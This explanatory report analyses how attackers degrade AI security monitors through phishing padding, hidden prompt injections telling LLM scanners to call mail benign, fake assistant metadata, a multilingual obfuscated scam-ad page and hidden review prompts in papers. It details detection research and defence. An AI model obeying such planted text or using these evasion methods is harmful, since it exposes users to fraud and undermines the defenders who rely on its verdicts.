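# What attackers gain from degrading AI security monitors: wrong labels, delayed alerts and evasion

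## How an AI security monitor reaches a verdict, and what an attacker can change

An AI security monitor uses machine learning or a language model to decide whether a message, file, web page or event is harmful. Email filters are the most familiar kind. Others include malware scanners, phishing-site detectors and systems that review advertisements before publication. Each examines an item and produces a verdict, which may be a label, a score or an alert. Other software then acts on the verdict, usually before anyone has looked at the item.

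A phishing email poses as a message from a trustworthy sender to collect passwords or money, and it works only if it reaches someone. Its author benefits if the filter mistakes it for ordinary mail. A correct verdict is also of little use to the defender if it comes after the victim has typed in a password, and a monitor that breaks down while processing a message may protect nobody from it. To tell these cases apart, we need to know where in the process the verdict arises and what happens to it afterwards.

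### One email, from sender to mailbox

A criminal might send an email that claims to come from a company's payroll office and asks the recipient to confirm their bank details on a linked page that collects passwords. If the company uses Microsoft Defender for Office 365, a commercial email filter, the message goes through a process that Microsoft's published description divides into four phases. Its exact path depends on how the company has set up the product.

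In the first phase, the filter checks where the message comes from. It blocks internet addresses and domains with a bad reputation and slows down senders that submit too much at once. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers now get past these blocks fairly easily. An attacker can use a newly registered domain, which has no bad reputation for the filter to detect.

In the second phase, the filter checks the sender's identity. Three standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) let the receiving system check that a server may send mail for a domain and that the message carries a valid signature. These checks make it hard to forge mail from the company's real domain, but they do not stop a criminal who registers a lookalike domain and authenticates it properly. The filter therefore also looks for names that resemble the company's and for senders who impersonate the recipient's usual correspondents.

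The third check covers the message's content. Antivirus software scans attachments for known malware. Some machine-learning models look for signs of phishing in the headers, body and links, while others use the message's structure and word frequencies. Software also opens attachments and suspicious links in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and observes what they do.

Vendors have recently added language models to this phase. Microsoft's filter uses one to analyse a message's intent, then assigns the threat to a category such as payroll fraud or gift card scam before delivery. The first target was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* (Cohen, 2025) announced the extension to phishing. Cisco (2024) explains more clearly how its own product works. The product sends a large language model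 the text and headers of a suspicious email, the findings of other detectors and a prompt with instructions for classifying the email. The model returns the final classification. If the product sends only suspicious emails to the model, the model never processes those that the earlier detectors don't flag.

The mail system then acts on the label. CIAOPS's *Exchange Online email flow end to end process and security measures* (2025) explains that Microsoft's system usually delivers safe mail to the mailbox and sends the rest to quarantine or the junk folder. Microsoft's filter also scores how likely a message is to come from a bulk sender, and administrators choose the level at which bulk mail counts as spam. Some mail services sort newsletters and offers into a promotions folder, where recipients can still open them but often don't.

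The fourth phase takes place after mail is delivered. The filter rewrites each link so that a click passes through Microsoft's servers, which check the site's latest reputation before letting the user continue. Zero-hour auto purge goes back into mailboxes and neutralises messages that the filter has since recognised as malicious. Users can report unwanted mail that the filter missed or legitimate mail that it wrongly flagged, and administrators can submit a message for another review. *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability* (soumyamishra, 2025) announced that Microsoft's system would use a language model to explain to administrators why it had classed a submission as spam, phishing, bulk or clean.

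The criminal chooses the email's domain, display name, wording, underlying code, attachment and link, and also controls the page behind the link, which can look harmless when a scanner visits and change later. The criminal usually can't change the model or the rules that turn a label into an action. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference on such attacks from the US standards institute NIST, classifies control over the email and page as control over testing data. It separates this from control over training data, which an attacker may gain when a filter learns from the mail it receives. It also traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A sentence in the payroll email can therefore work as an instruction to the model that is supposed to judge the email,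 an attack known as prompt injection.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the filter works inside, either. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that rely only on sending inputs and observing the verdicts, and recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand tries. They also mention researchers who trained an imitation of the email protection sold by the security company Proofpoint, studied it, and used what they learned to get past the real product. No real-world attack followed from this demonstration.

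### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Monitors commonly derive a label from a score. A phishing classifier might give each email a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for emails that look more like phishing, and the filter quarantines everything at or above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an email that scores 0.93 goes to quarantine and one that scores 0.88 goes to the inbox. An attacker therefore only has to get the email's score slightly below the threshold, even if the email still looks suspicious.

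*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses the standard definitions of a classifier's two possible errors: a false negative is a harmful item passed as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless item flagged as harmful. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In mail filtering, harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small rise in the false positive rate can produce many false alarms.

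A hypothetical company receives 100,000 emails a day, of which 1,000 are phishing. At a threshold of 0.9, its filter catches 950 of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones, or one in a thousand. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.7, the filter catches 990 phishing emails but wrongly flags 990 harmless ones, or one in a hundred. It stops 40 more phishing emails but quarantines 891 more harmless ones, and half of the quarantined mail is now legitimate. Few companies would tolerate that for long, so thresholds stay fairly high, and attackers can get malicious emails through by keeping their scores below the threshold.

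### Four outcomes

The first thing an attacker may gain is a wrong label, a verdict that puts an item in the wrong class. Someone sending a phishing email wants it labeled "safe", but "promotional", which is also wrong, still helps because the recipient can open the message in that folder. An attacker may also want harmless activity labeled malicious. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and block them.

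A late verdict is correct but arrives after some or all of the harm is done. The natural measure is time to alert, which runs from the start of the attack or the arrival of the item to the first usable alert. Some lateness is deliberate, because thorough analysis takes time and people expect their mail at once. Microsoft's filter, for example, sandboxes certain linked files asynchronously, so it can deliver the message without waiting for the analysis to finish.

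The third outcome is no verdict, which happens when the monitor refuses, returns an error, times out or produces output that the surrounding software cannot read as a label. Language models have made this outcome more likely because they produce free text and can decline a task. The system then follows a preset rule. A system that fails open lets the item through, and one that fails closed holds it. A single product can do both. When a user clicks a link in a delivered email to a file that Microsoft's sandbox is still examining, the filter shows a warning page until the result is in. This amounts to failing closed for the link after letting the email through.

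Attackers presumably want full evasion most. In full evasion, a harmful item reaches its target and takes effect without any layer of the defence raising an alert.

These four outcomes overlap, because full evasion can result from any of the other three. A wrong label, a late verdict or a missing verdict is a failure of one monitor, whereas full evasion is a failure of the whole defence. The payroll email may get through because the classifier labelled it safe, because the sandbox finished after the last victim had clicked and nobody was alerted to the result, or because the language model returned an error and the system failed open. None of these failures guarantees full evasion. Even if the classifier labels the email safe, the check at the moment of the click may still stop the victim.

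The outcomes that concern a single monitor also overlap. An email that the filter passes at nine o'clock and purges at ten has received a wrong label, judged by the first verdict, or a late verdict, judged by the last. A timeout after thirty seconds counts as no verdict, but with a five-minute limit the same analysis might have produced a correct, late one. If software writes "clean" whenever it cannot parse the model's answer, a missing verdict becomes a wrong label and the records no longer show the failure. SpamBayes, a spam filter that Barreno and colleagues studied, has a third label, "unsure", which may or may not count as a verdict. They observe that in practice what matters is whether the user sees the message, and users do see the unsure ones.

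### What other classifications call these outcomes

"Evasion" has a wider meaning in the research literature than in this report. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define an evasion attack as any tampering with a model's input that changes its output. Vassilev and colleagues define it as making inputs whose classification the attacker can change, often with a very small alteration. Under these definitions, a researcher who gets one classifier to mislabel one image has carried out an evasion attack, even if the classifier isn't part of any defence and nobody is harmed. In this report, that result counts as a wrong label.

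Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked uncertain, the investigators found 100 that real attackers had altered to confuse it, mostly by simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as real-world evasion, but on this evidence it was not full evasion, because those 100 pages still went to an analyst. The attackers avoided an immediate "phishing" verdict and gained however long the analyst took, which may or may not have been enough for them.

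Established taxonomies classify attacks differently. The oldest of the three considered here was published by Barreno and colleagues in 2006 and extended in 2010. It sorts attacks into eight classes using three axes with two options each. An attack either influences the system's training or exploits a system already trained. It violates either integrity, when harmful items get in as false negatives, or availability, when the system denies service, usually through false positives. It is either targeted at a particular item or indiscriminate across many. An attacker who rewords the payroll email to get it past a trained classifier is attacking integrity without influencing training, and the attack is targeted if that particular email has to get through.

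The scheme is clear and has lasted well, but it barely accounts for time. Barreno and colleagues model the contest as a game in which each item has a cost, *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*), where *x* is the item, *f*(*x*) is the label the classifier gives it and *y* is the true label. Each label is either 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful, with no value for a classifier that gives no answer. The formula also has no term for when the label arrives, so a correct label has the same cost after nine hours as after one second. Barreno and colleagues mention delay once, in a hypothetical case where a spammer sends many emails with images to a filter that analyses images slowly, and the backlog delays or even blocks messages. They classify this as an attack on availability and add that such attacks on the learning component were uncommon, probably because anyone who wanted to deny service had easier ways to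 do it.

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, explicitly covers delay. It keeps integrity and availability as categories and adds privacy, with a further category for the misuse of generative models. It defines an attack on availability as interference with "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, so slowness counts as a violation even when every label is correct. These attacks include energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume far more computation than usual. For language models, they also include planted text that sets the model a time-consuming task before it answers, and planted text that makes it return an empty output. The first kind of planted text would delay a monitor's verdict, and the second would prevent one. The evidence for both comes from proof-of-concept demonstrations. The definition doesn't fit monitors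 perfectly, because it concerns other users losing access to a service, while someone attacking a monitor may want to delay the verdict on a single email and leave the service running well for everyone else.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a regularly revised catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each entry has a maturity rating, which from lowest to highest is Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. In the July 2026 version, evading an AI model with inputs that keep it from correctly identifying their contents is rated Realized. Denial of AI service, through floods of requests or inputs that demand heavy and useless computation, is rated Demonstrated. Sending chaff, which is junk that triggers many detections and wastes the time of the analysts who must review them, is rated Feasible.

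The ATLAS entry that deals most directly with delay covers resource-intensive queries, including inputs built to maximise energy use and "decision latency", and is rated Feasible. MITRE files it under cost harvesting, whose stated aim is to run up the victim's bills. An attacker who slows a monitor to gain a few hours for a phishing campaign uses the same technique for a different purpose, which ATLAS does not list. ATLAS comes closest to the idea of full evasion. Besides the technique of evading a model, it has a broader heading, defense evasion, for attackers who try to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software throughout an intrusion. Researchers sometimes make narrower divisions to suit an experiment, as Koide and colleagues did when they distinguished three effects of attacks on phishing-site detectors.

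### The same 10,000 emails under different verdicts

How much each outcome is worth to an attacker depends on when people click. Every number in the following example is invented.

At nine in the morning a criminal sends the payroll email to 10,000 people. If it stays in the inbox, 5 percent of them will sooner or later click the link, and each click counts as one victim. Of these clicks, 30 percent come in the first hour and 85 percent within nine hours. People read the promotions folder less, and there only 1 percent ever click, with the same timing. Then

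victims = *N* × *c* × *F*(*t*)

where *N* is the number of emails delivered, *c* is the share of recipients who would eventually click in that folder, and *F*(*t*) is the share of those clicks that come before the filter removes the email at time *t*. If nobody ever removes it, *F*(*t*) is 1.

| What happens to the emails | Calculation | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe, never removed | 10,000 × 0.05 × 1 | 500 |
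| Labelled promotional, never removed | 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 | 100 |
| Delivered to the inbox, removed after one hour | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 | 150 |
| Delivered to the inbox, removed after nine hours | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.85 | 425 |
| No verdict, system fails open, never removed | 10,000 × 0.05 × 1 | 500 |
| No verdict, system fails closed | 0 × 0.05 | 0 |

Removal after nine hours spares only 75 people, so an attacker who can delay a correct verdict that long gets 85 percent of what a permanent mistake would have brought. Most of the gain comes early, with 275 people becoming victims between hours one and nine. A taxonomy that leaves out time misses what attackers gain from delay.

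The email that the filter labels promotional and never relabels deceives 100 people, while the one it removes after an hour deceives 150. An uncorrected wrong label can therefore do less harm than a late removal. This can reverse if the criminal repeats the attack. Because the promotional email raised no alert, the criminal can send the same message from the same domain every morning for five days and deceive 500 people. When the filter removes an email after an hour, the defenders learn which domain to block, and they may stop the later mailings.

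Failing open produces the same 500 victims as labeling the messages "safe". However, the defender's records should show 10,000 errors in the first case and 10,000 "safe" verdicts in the second, and a sudden run of errors at least gives the defender something to investigate.

Attacks rarely work every time, and a success rate measured on one monitor, one item at a time, can badly overstate what an attacker would achieve against a defence that treats similar messages as a single campaign. Suppose the criminal's trick leaves the monitor without a verdict on 40 percent of the emails and the filter quarantines the rest. A study that counted missing verdicts as successes would report an attack success rate of 40 percent. The 4,000 emails that get through would lead to 200 victims if nobody removed them. But if the filter uses the 6,000 quarantined copies to find and remove the others within an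 hour, the number of victims falls to 60, which is 12 percent of the original 500.

Failing closed brings the number of victims to zero, but it may not suit every system because it applies to all the mail that the monitor cannot judge. If the same overload leaves 2,000 ordinary messages without a verdict, all 2,000 wait in quarantine until somebody releases them. An attacker who only wants to stop the company's mail can therefore succeed by sending 10,000 emails, even if nobody reads them.

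## Phishing emails disguised as newsletters and routine business mail

A phishing email needs words that alarm or tempt its reader, but those words also raise the suspicion score a detector gives it. In the spring of 2026, some attackers kept this wording and added several paragraphs of harmless text that the recipient would never see. Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two of these emails in a post that IT Brew dates to 5 May.

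The first email posed as a notice from a cloud-storage provider and urged readers to act before the provider closed their files. Criminals often use this lure to steal passwords or spread malware. The email's code also contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter from a public archive of marketing emails, including membership discounts, a long list of excluded products and the company's postal address. The attacker had set the font size of this passage to zero, so a person saw only the storage notice, but a filter that processed the raw code also received the small print. The hidden passage opened with the lure's own warning, repeated three times, which probably didn't help the disguise.

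The second email used health insurance as its lure. Its hidden text, in small letters that almost matched the background colour, was a passage from a romance novel published online. In the passage, three colleagues discuss a guide they are preparing and agree to keep its tone calm and clear. Bertiger and Wescott suggest that the attacker wanted the email to resemble the stories that writers send their subscribers through Substack or Patreon.

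The analysts inferred this from the kind of text they found. Neither email contains a request for a particular label, and whoever wrote them may have been content with any verdict other than "malicious". Bertiger and Wescott call this padding indirect prompt injection, although the hidden text contains no instruction. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls it hidden text salting.

### How harmless words lower a score

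Padding is easiest to understand in a simple statistical filter. A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, and gives the word a weight:

weight(*w*) = ln [ *P*(*w* | spam) / *P*(*w* | legitimate) ]

Here *P*(*w* | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word *w*, and *P*(*w* | legitimate) is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and negative if it is less common. The filter adds the weights of the words in an email to a constant that reflects how common spam is overall, then compares the total with a threshold.

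Suppose that "expires" appears in 8 percent of spam and 2 percent of legitimate mail. Its weight is ln 4, or about 1.39. If "footwear" appears in 0.1 percent of spam and 0.3 percent of legitimate mail, its weight is about −1.10. For a fake storage notice with a total weight of 4.0, the filter calculates a 98 percent probability of spam. If it quarantines mail at 90 percent, the threshold is a total of about 2.2. Adding two hidden words with the same weight as "footwear" lowers the total to 1.8, or 86 percent, so the filter delivers the email even though it still contains every suspicious word.

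Spammers used this trick long before filters contained language models. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested it on two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which both add up weights but learn them differently. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then worked out how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam through.

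Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught, because spammers had already used so many of them that an arbitrary word had become a sign of spam. The most common English words helped, but an attacker needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, 112 words were enough for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the other. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 words for the naive Bayes filter and 9 for the other, but finding them took more than 60,000 test messages.

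These filters were already unusually strict because Lowd and Meek allowed them to block 10 percent of legitimate mail. When the researchers briefly tried a more lenient 5 percent, the filters became easier to evade.

Lowd and Meek assumed that an average spammer would have trouble getting legitimate email, so they took their good words from sources such as news articles. Attackers can now get legitimate email from public newsletter archives. Lowd and Meek also expected attackers to disguise their word lists as plausible text, either by finding suitable paragraphs online or by generating sentences with a language model. The Adidas small print and the novel are examples of the first method. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), by Barracuda, another email security company, describes what looks like the second. Barracuda had detected more than a million phishing emails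 since April that promised retail rewards and contained hidden stories or project notes. It argues that AI lets attackers give each email different padding at no cost.

Varied padding may weaken frequent retraining, the one remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective, because a filter can learn less from the last campaign when attackers reuse fewer words. Lowd and Meek's attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to nearly 100 percent. Once retrained on padded spam, the filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks, because words that spammers overuse soon stop counting as signs of legitimate mail.

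In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer detectors. They added text from harmless emails to phishing and spam messages until that text made up a set share of the body. They measured each detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged emails that are harmful with the share of harmful emails that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

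| Harmless share of the body | SpamBayes | DistilBERT phishing model | Detector based on senders and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 40 percent | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 80 percent | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

SpamBayes, which scores individual words, missed almost all the harmful mail once harmless text made up four-fifths of each email body. The performance of DistilBERT, a small language model already trained to recognise phishing, fell much less. The last column shows results for Shang and colleagues' own detector, which looks mainly at relations that padding can't change, such as whether the sender's domain matches the link's domain. The comparison favours their detector somewhat, because they refitted it on the padded emails but left DistilBERT unchanged. They also didn't test an attacker who tampers with the sender and link details that the detector relies on.

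*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that random harmless padding had no effect on a simple detector of malicious instructions in email, but words chosen with knowledge of the detector's weights, such as "please" and "creative", made it miss attacks.

### How padding may sway a language model

A large language model's answer depends on everything the filter sends it, rather than on a sum of word weights. Padding a phishing email makes the suspicious sentences a smaller part of the text and can make the whole message look like another kind of mail. Either effect might change the model's answer.

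*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) provides some laboratory evidence for the first effect. The experiments kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and surrounded them with more and more harmless ones. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, became worse at detecting the harmful sentences in all three collections of text for which the paper shows results. This may not apply directly to mail filters, because Llama 3's task was to find harmful sentences, while a mail filter has to reach one verdict on a whole message.

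Cisco Talos illustrated the second effect with a phishing email that posed as a password notice from Outlook. When Talos gave GPT-4o mini the email's entire code, the model accurately described the email's intent as "Request Action". A little hidden text changed this to "Schedule Meeting". In another test, hidden text changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "positive". GPT-4o mini is a small model, long since surpassed by newer ones, and neither answer was a final verdict on the email. Talos presents them as examples of what could go wrong if a defender used language models carelessly, and describes the effect of hidden text on real defences as "underexplored".

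Padding can also make a capable model more likely to flag an email. Sublime's AI analyst, a system that investigates suspicious messages, flagged the health-insurance lure and identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade spam filters. A person would presumably also be suspicious of an insurance notice that contained three paragraphs of a novel.

Talos recommends removing hidden text before the model receives the email. This takes care because legitimate senders also hide text, for example when an email contains separate layouts for phones and computers. Attackers also combine several methods of concealment, so the text stays hidden from the recipient even if software undoes one of them. Even so, Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found substantial hidden text, often copied from legitimate sources,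 in 59 of 386 phishing emails. Other attackers hide single characters inside words, as in a campaign that Microsoft (2026) detected in February.

### What a "promotional" label does for an attacker

If padding makes a scam look like a newsletter, the scam may get a label somewhere between "phishing" and "safe". Gmail, for example, automatically sorts mail into categories. Google's *Organize your emails into categories* describes Promotions as the place for deals and offers. Primary holds mail from people the user knows and messages that don't appear in other tabs.

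Google's *Add or remove inbox categories in Gmail* describes Promotions as a section of the inbox. Kajabi, which sells tools to online businesses, tells its customers that Gmail doesn't mark mail in Promotions as spam. A phishing email in Promotions has therefore not been quarantined.

The disguise also makes the recipient less likely to notice the email. Gmail sends notifications of new mail only for the Primary category, so someone who relies on them won't hear about an email filed under Promotions. Google's *Introducing a new purchase tracking view and more relevant promotions in Gmail* announced that users would be able to sort promotions by relevance, which favours the senders they engage with most. An unknown sender would presumably end up near the bottom. But Google also planned to highlight upcoming deals and timely offers, which might conceivably help a fake offer with a deadline.

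A "safe" label serves the attacker better than a newsletter label because it puts the email among the recipient's ordinary correspondence, where a storage warning or an invoice looks believable. The same warning looks out of place between two discount offers. How much the attacker loses from a newsletter label depends on the lure. A payroll request that needs an answer by noon is nearly worthless if the recipient opens the promotions tab once a week, but a fake gift card looks natural there and can wait a few days.

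How much an attacker gains from imitating a newsletter also depends on the recipient's email settings. Gmail users can switch the categories off, and for them it makes little difference whether an email is classed as "promotional" or "safe". If administrators have set Microsoft's filter to be strict with bulk mail, a phishing email could land in the junk folder because it looks like a newsletter.

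### Emails that address the model directly

Besides padding an email, an attacker can tell the model how to classify it. On 6 September 2025 a criminal sent an email that supposedly contained an invoice from Booking.com. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, which reports an analysis by the security company StrongestLayer, hidden text in the email instructed language models to classify it as benign and gave them an assessment to adopt, which described a routine, low-risk billing matter. The attacker also added irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check an email's language.

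When opened, the attached file exploited a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then fetched a second malicious file. The second file also contained hidden text for language models, so the attacker apparently expected AI scanners at more than one point. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) had already described a fake password notice with hidden AI instructions in August.

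SC Media doesn't name any scanner that obeyed the command in the false invoice. In a laboratory test reported in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), forged safety verdicts led one commercial AI judge to pass 19 to 29 percent of the phishing emails it had flagged. Putting a command in an invoice is risky for the attacker, though, because legitimate invoices don't contain instructions to language models. A defender who finds such instructions has strong evidence of an attack.

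*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 25 June 2026) describes phishing emails that attackers sent from compromised business accounts. The emails asked recipients to review a shared document before a deadline. A button led through a Google address and several redirects to a page that collected passwords. Below the button, after a long blank space, small grey text imitated metadata from a web browser, the kind of information an AI assistant might receive about a user's open tabs. It was followed by a conversation copied from an unrelated customer-support ticket, which made the email look like ordinary business correspondence.

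The false metadata described an empty browser tab as the one the user was looking at, and contained no request for a verdict. It was written in the first person, as though the assistant were explaining how it handled such information. Scholten and Filar, who also work at Sublime, think the attackers wanted the model to mistake this text for its own reasoning and examine the empty tab instead of the phishing message above it. The passage ended by stating that the assistant ignores embedded instructions, which they interpret as another attempt to pass off the attackers' text as the model's own. They are less sure about the purpose of the metadata's format, which might also have served to track the phishing kit or to signal to a page later in the chain.

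The fake Booking.com invoice works only if the model follows an order in the message it is judging. The browser text instead relies on the model mistaking part of the message for trusted information about its task, so a rule against obeying commands in emails might not stop it. Sublime's system flagged these emails too, and the hidden text was one of the warning signs, along with the redirects, the unrelated conversation and a sender who had never written to the company before.

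### How often these emails get through

Bertiger and Wescott write that overt prompt injection made up less than 1 percent of what Sublime saw. Scholten and Filar say that attempts to get a benign verdict from the model, as in the two emails from May, account for almost all the prompt injection Sublime has seen in real mail. Wescott told IT Brew that he had first noticed padding about three months before the interview and had seen "a few dozen" unique cases that week alone.

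None of the examples Sublime published got past its product. In the storage scam, the product picked up the impersonated brand, the urgent language, the suspicious links and the unfamiliar sender. Newsletter text doesn't hide most of these signs, which fits Shang and colleagues' finding that padding barely affected a detector based on senders and links. Bertiger and Wescott still think rich hidden text could change the verdict when the other warning signs are weak. "We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew, although he could imagine a situation in which it would.

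Security companies can only describe the emails that somebody noticed, so a padded email that fools a filter and is never reported doesn't appear in anyone's figures. Barracuda's figure of a million counts detections. It shows that attackers use padding on a large scale, but it doesn't show what share of padded emails got through. The technique's popularity doesn't prove that it works either, since padding takes almost no effort and attackers may add it just in case. The companies also sell the filters, so they have little reason to publicise their own failures.

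Cisco Talos reports one effect on a deployed product. A phishing email impersonating the American tool retailer Harbor Freight had visible text in English but also contained hidden French words, which caused Microsoft's filter to misidentify the email's language. A spam rule that depends on the language could then fail to apply. Language detection is an intermediate step, however, and Talos doesn't say that the filter labeled the email safe.

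### Hidden text for the recipient's assistant

In October 2026, Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails that contained hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the text was meant for the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent, which could persuade them to open it.

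The attackers used other methods to avoid the filter. The email that Barracuda examined came from a public-sector domain, had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and carried a spam score that marked it as trusted. The attackers protected its attachment with a password and put the password in the body of the email. A person could open the file, but Barracuda says this method creates a blind spot for traditional email security.

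An assistant that calls such an email urgent hasn't failed as a security monitor, because the filter has already let the email through and nobody asked the assistant whether it was harmful. The instructions can still help the attacker gain more from each delivered email. If the assistant's summary also covers the promotions tab, they could recover some of the attention that emails lose by landing there. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who acted on that summary could send money to the attacker. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

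## Hidden requests for approval in advertisements, academic papers and job applications

If a language model checks advertisements, a scam advertiser can hide a request for approval in the web page the advertisement links to. A web page offers more hiding places than a phishing email because it can run scripts. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a page that used many of them at once. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) analyses the page in detail.

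The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Visitors who clicked the discount got a "Buy Now" button that led to a shop on another site. The page's code also contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. One claimed that new instructions had replaced the model's old ones and that a compliance team had already checked the content, then repeated the word "approved" several times.

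### Why the page repeated its request 24 times

Whoever writes such a page doesn't know how the reviewing software will read it. One system may pass the raw code to the model, another may extract the text first, and a third may open the page in a browser and take a screenshot. White text on a white background can remain after extraction but doesn't show up in a screenshot. Text inside an HTML attribute, a setting that browsers don't display, reaches a model that receives the raw code but may be lost in extraction. The attackers used both methods. They also shrank text to nothing, pushed it off the edge of the screen, put it inside an image file and drew it as pixels, which software can read only by recognising the letters.

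The attackers also split the request across several parts of the page, swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, encoded it, and translated it into languages including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. These changes can defeat a filter that searches for suspicious English phrases. In one attempt, they added text that looked like the end of the data the model was supposed to judge, along with a false record that the advertisement had passed validation. They had labelled their methods in the code as numbered layers.

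Unit 42 explains that one method getting past the security tools may be enough. If each of the 24 attempts had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. But the attempts aren't independent, because they all ask for the same thing, and a model that disregards the request in one place will probably disregard it elsewhere. Repetition therefore helps more with getting the text to the model than with persuading it, and each extra copy gives defenders another chance to find the attack. Three-quarters of the pages on which Unit 42 found hidden prompts contained only one.

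A script decoded some of the text and inserted it after a delay, so that scanners with a limited inspection time would finish before it appeared. This works only if the AI reviewer stays on the page long enough to see the text. The attackers presumably included copies with and without a delay because they couldn't know which would reach the reviewer.

### What Unit 42 found, and how it ranks attackers' aims

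Unit 42 calls the page the first real example it knows of malicious prompt injection designed to get past AI advertisement review, but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed advertisement checker. It doesn't name an advertising platform that accepted the glasses advertisement or a reviewing system that processed the page. Retellings often describe the attempt as a success. AI Productivity, a technology website, says the technique was "used successfully" against a commercial system, and SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild* claims that the page manipulated an AI reviewer "into approving" the advertisement. Unit 42 may have encouraged the mistake by announcing the first real-world "bypass" in its heading.

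Since Unit 42 could rarely tell which attacks worked, it ranked them by what the attacker wanted and how much harm success would do.

| Severity | What the attacker wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | To disrupt the output without lasting harm | Nonsense answers; one word repeated thousands of times |
| Medium | To sway a judgement that doesn't involve money | Praise for a job candidate; only positive reviews; refusal to process a page |
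| High | To make money or get harmful content past a gatekeeper | Approval of a scam advertisement; promotion of a phishing site; forced payments |
| Critical | To damage systems or expose confidential data | Deleted databases; leaked contact lists; a crashed server |

Approval of a scam ranks high in severity, and refusal ranks medium. Resource exhaustion ranks low if it only makes an answer longer, but critical if it could crash the computer running the model.

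This ranking covers AI systems of every kind and fits security monitors less well. If an advertisement checker fails open, meaning that it lets ads through when it gives no verdict, a scammer gains as much from making it refuse to answer as from making it approve the ad. An attack ranked "low" that only slows the checker may then be enough.

Attempts to bypass content moderation made up 9.5 percent of what Unit 42 saw according to its text, or 5.5 percent according to its chart. Requests for irrelevant output were more common, at 28.6 percent. Google searched an archive of the public web and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote businesses, few of them sophisticated. But its count of malicious cases rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

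### Instructions hidden in academic papers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Some reviewers now give the manuscript to a language model, often against the rules. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions for these models in their papers, using white or tiny text.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 papers with hidden prompts in a public preprint archive. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave the model an outline of the whole review, including strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention, such as small formatting problems. These outlines are the most deceptive of the prompts because a review with a few mild criticisms looks more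 genuine than one with none. The true number of papers is probably higher, since authors can remove the hidden text before making a manuscript public.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would use an instruction that didn't benefit the author, such as a request to review a different paper.

Laboratory tests show that hidden instructions can work very well. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, tested three small models on versions of one urology paper, some with deliberate flaws. Hidden praise raised the rate of acceptance recommendations from zero to nearly 100 percent and made the models worse at finding the flaws.

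How much an author gains from a hidden request depends on what the model would have recommended anyway. *Publish to Perish* (August 2025) tested the wording from the real papers on GPT-4o and concluded that the request for a positive review can't be called effective, because the model praised the papers without it.

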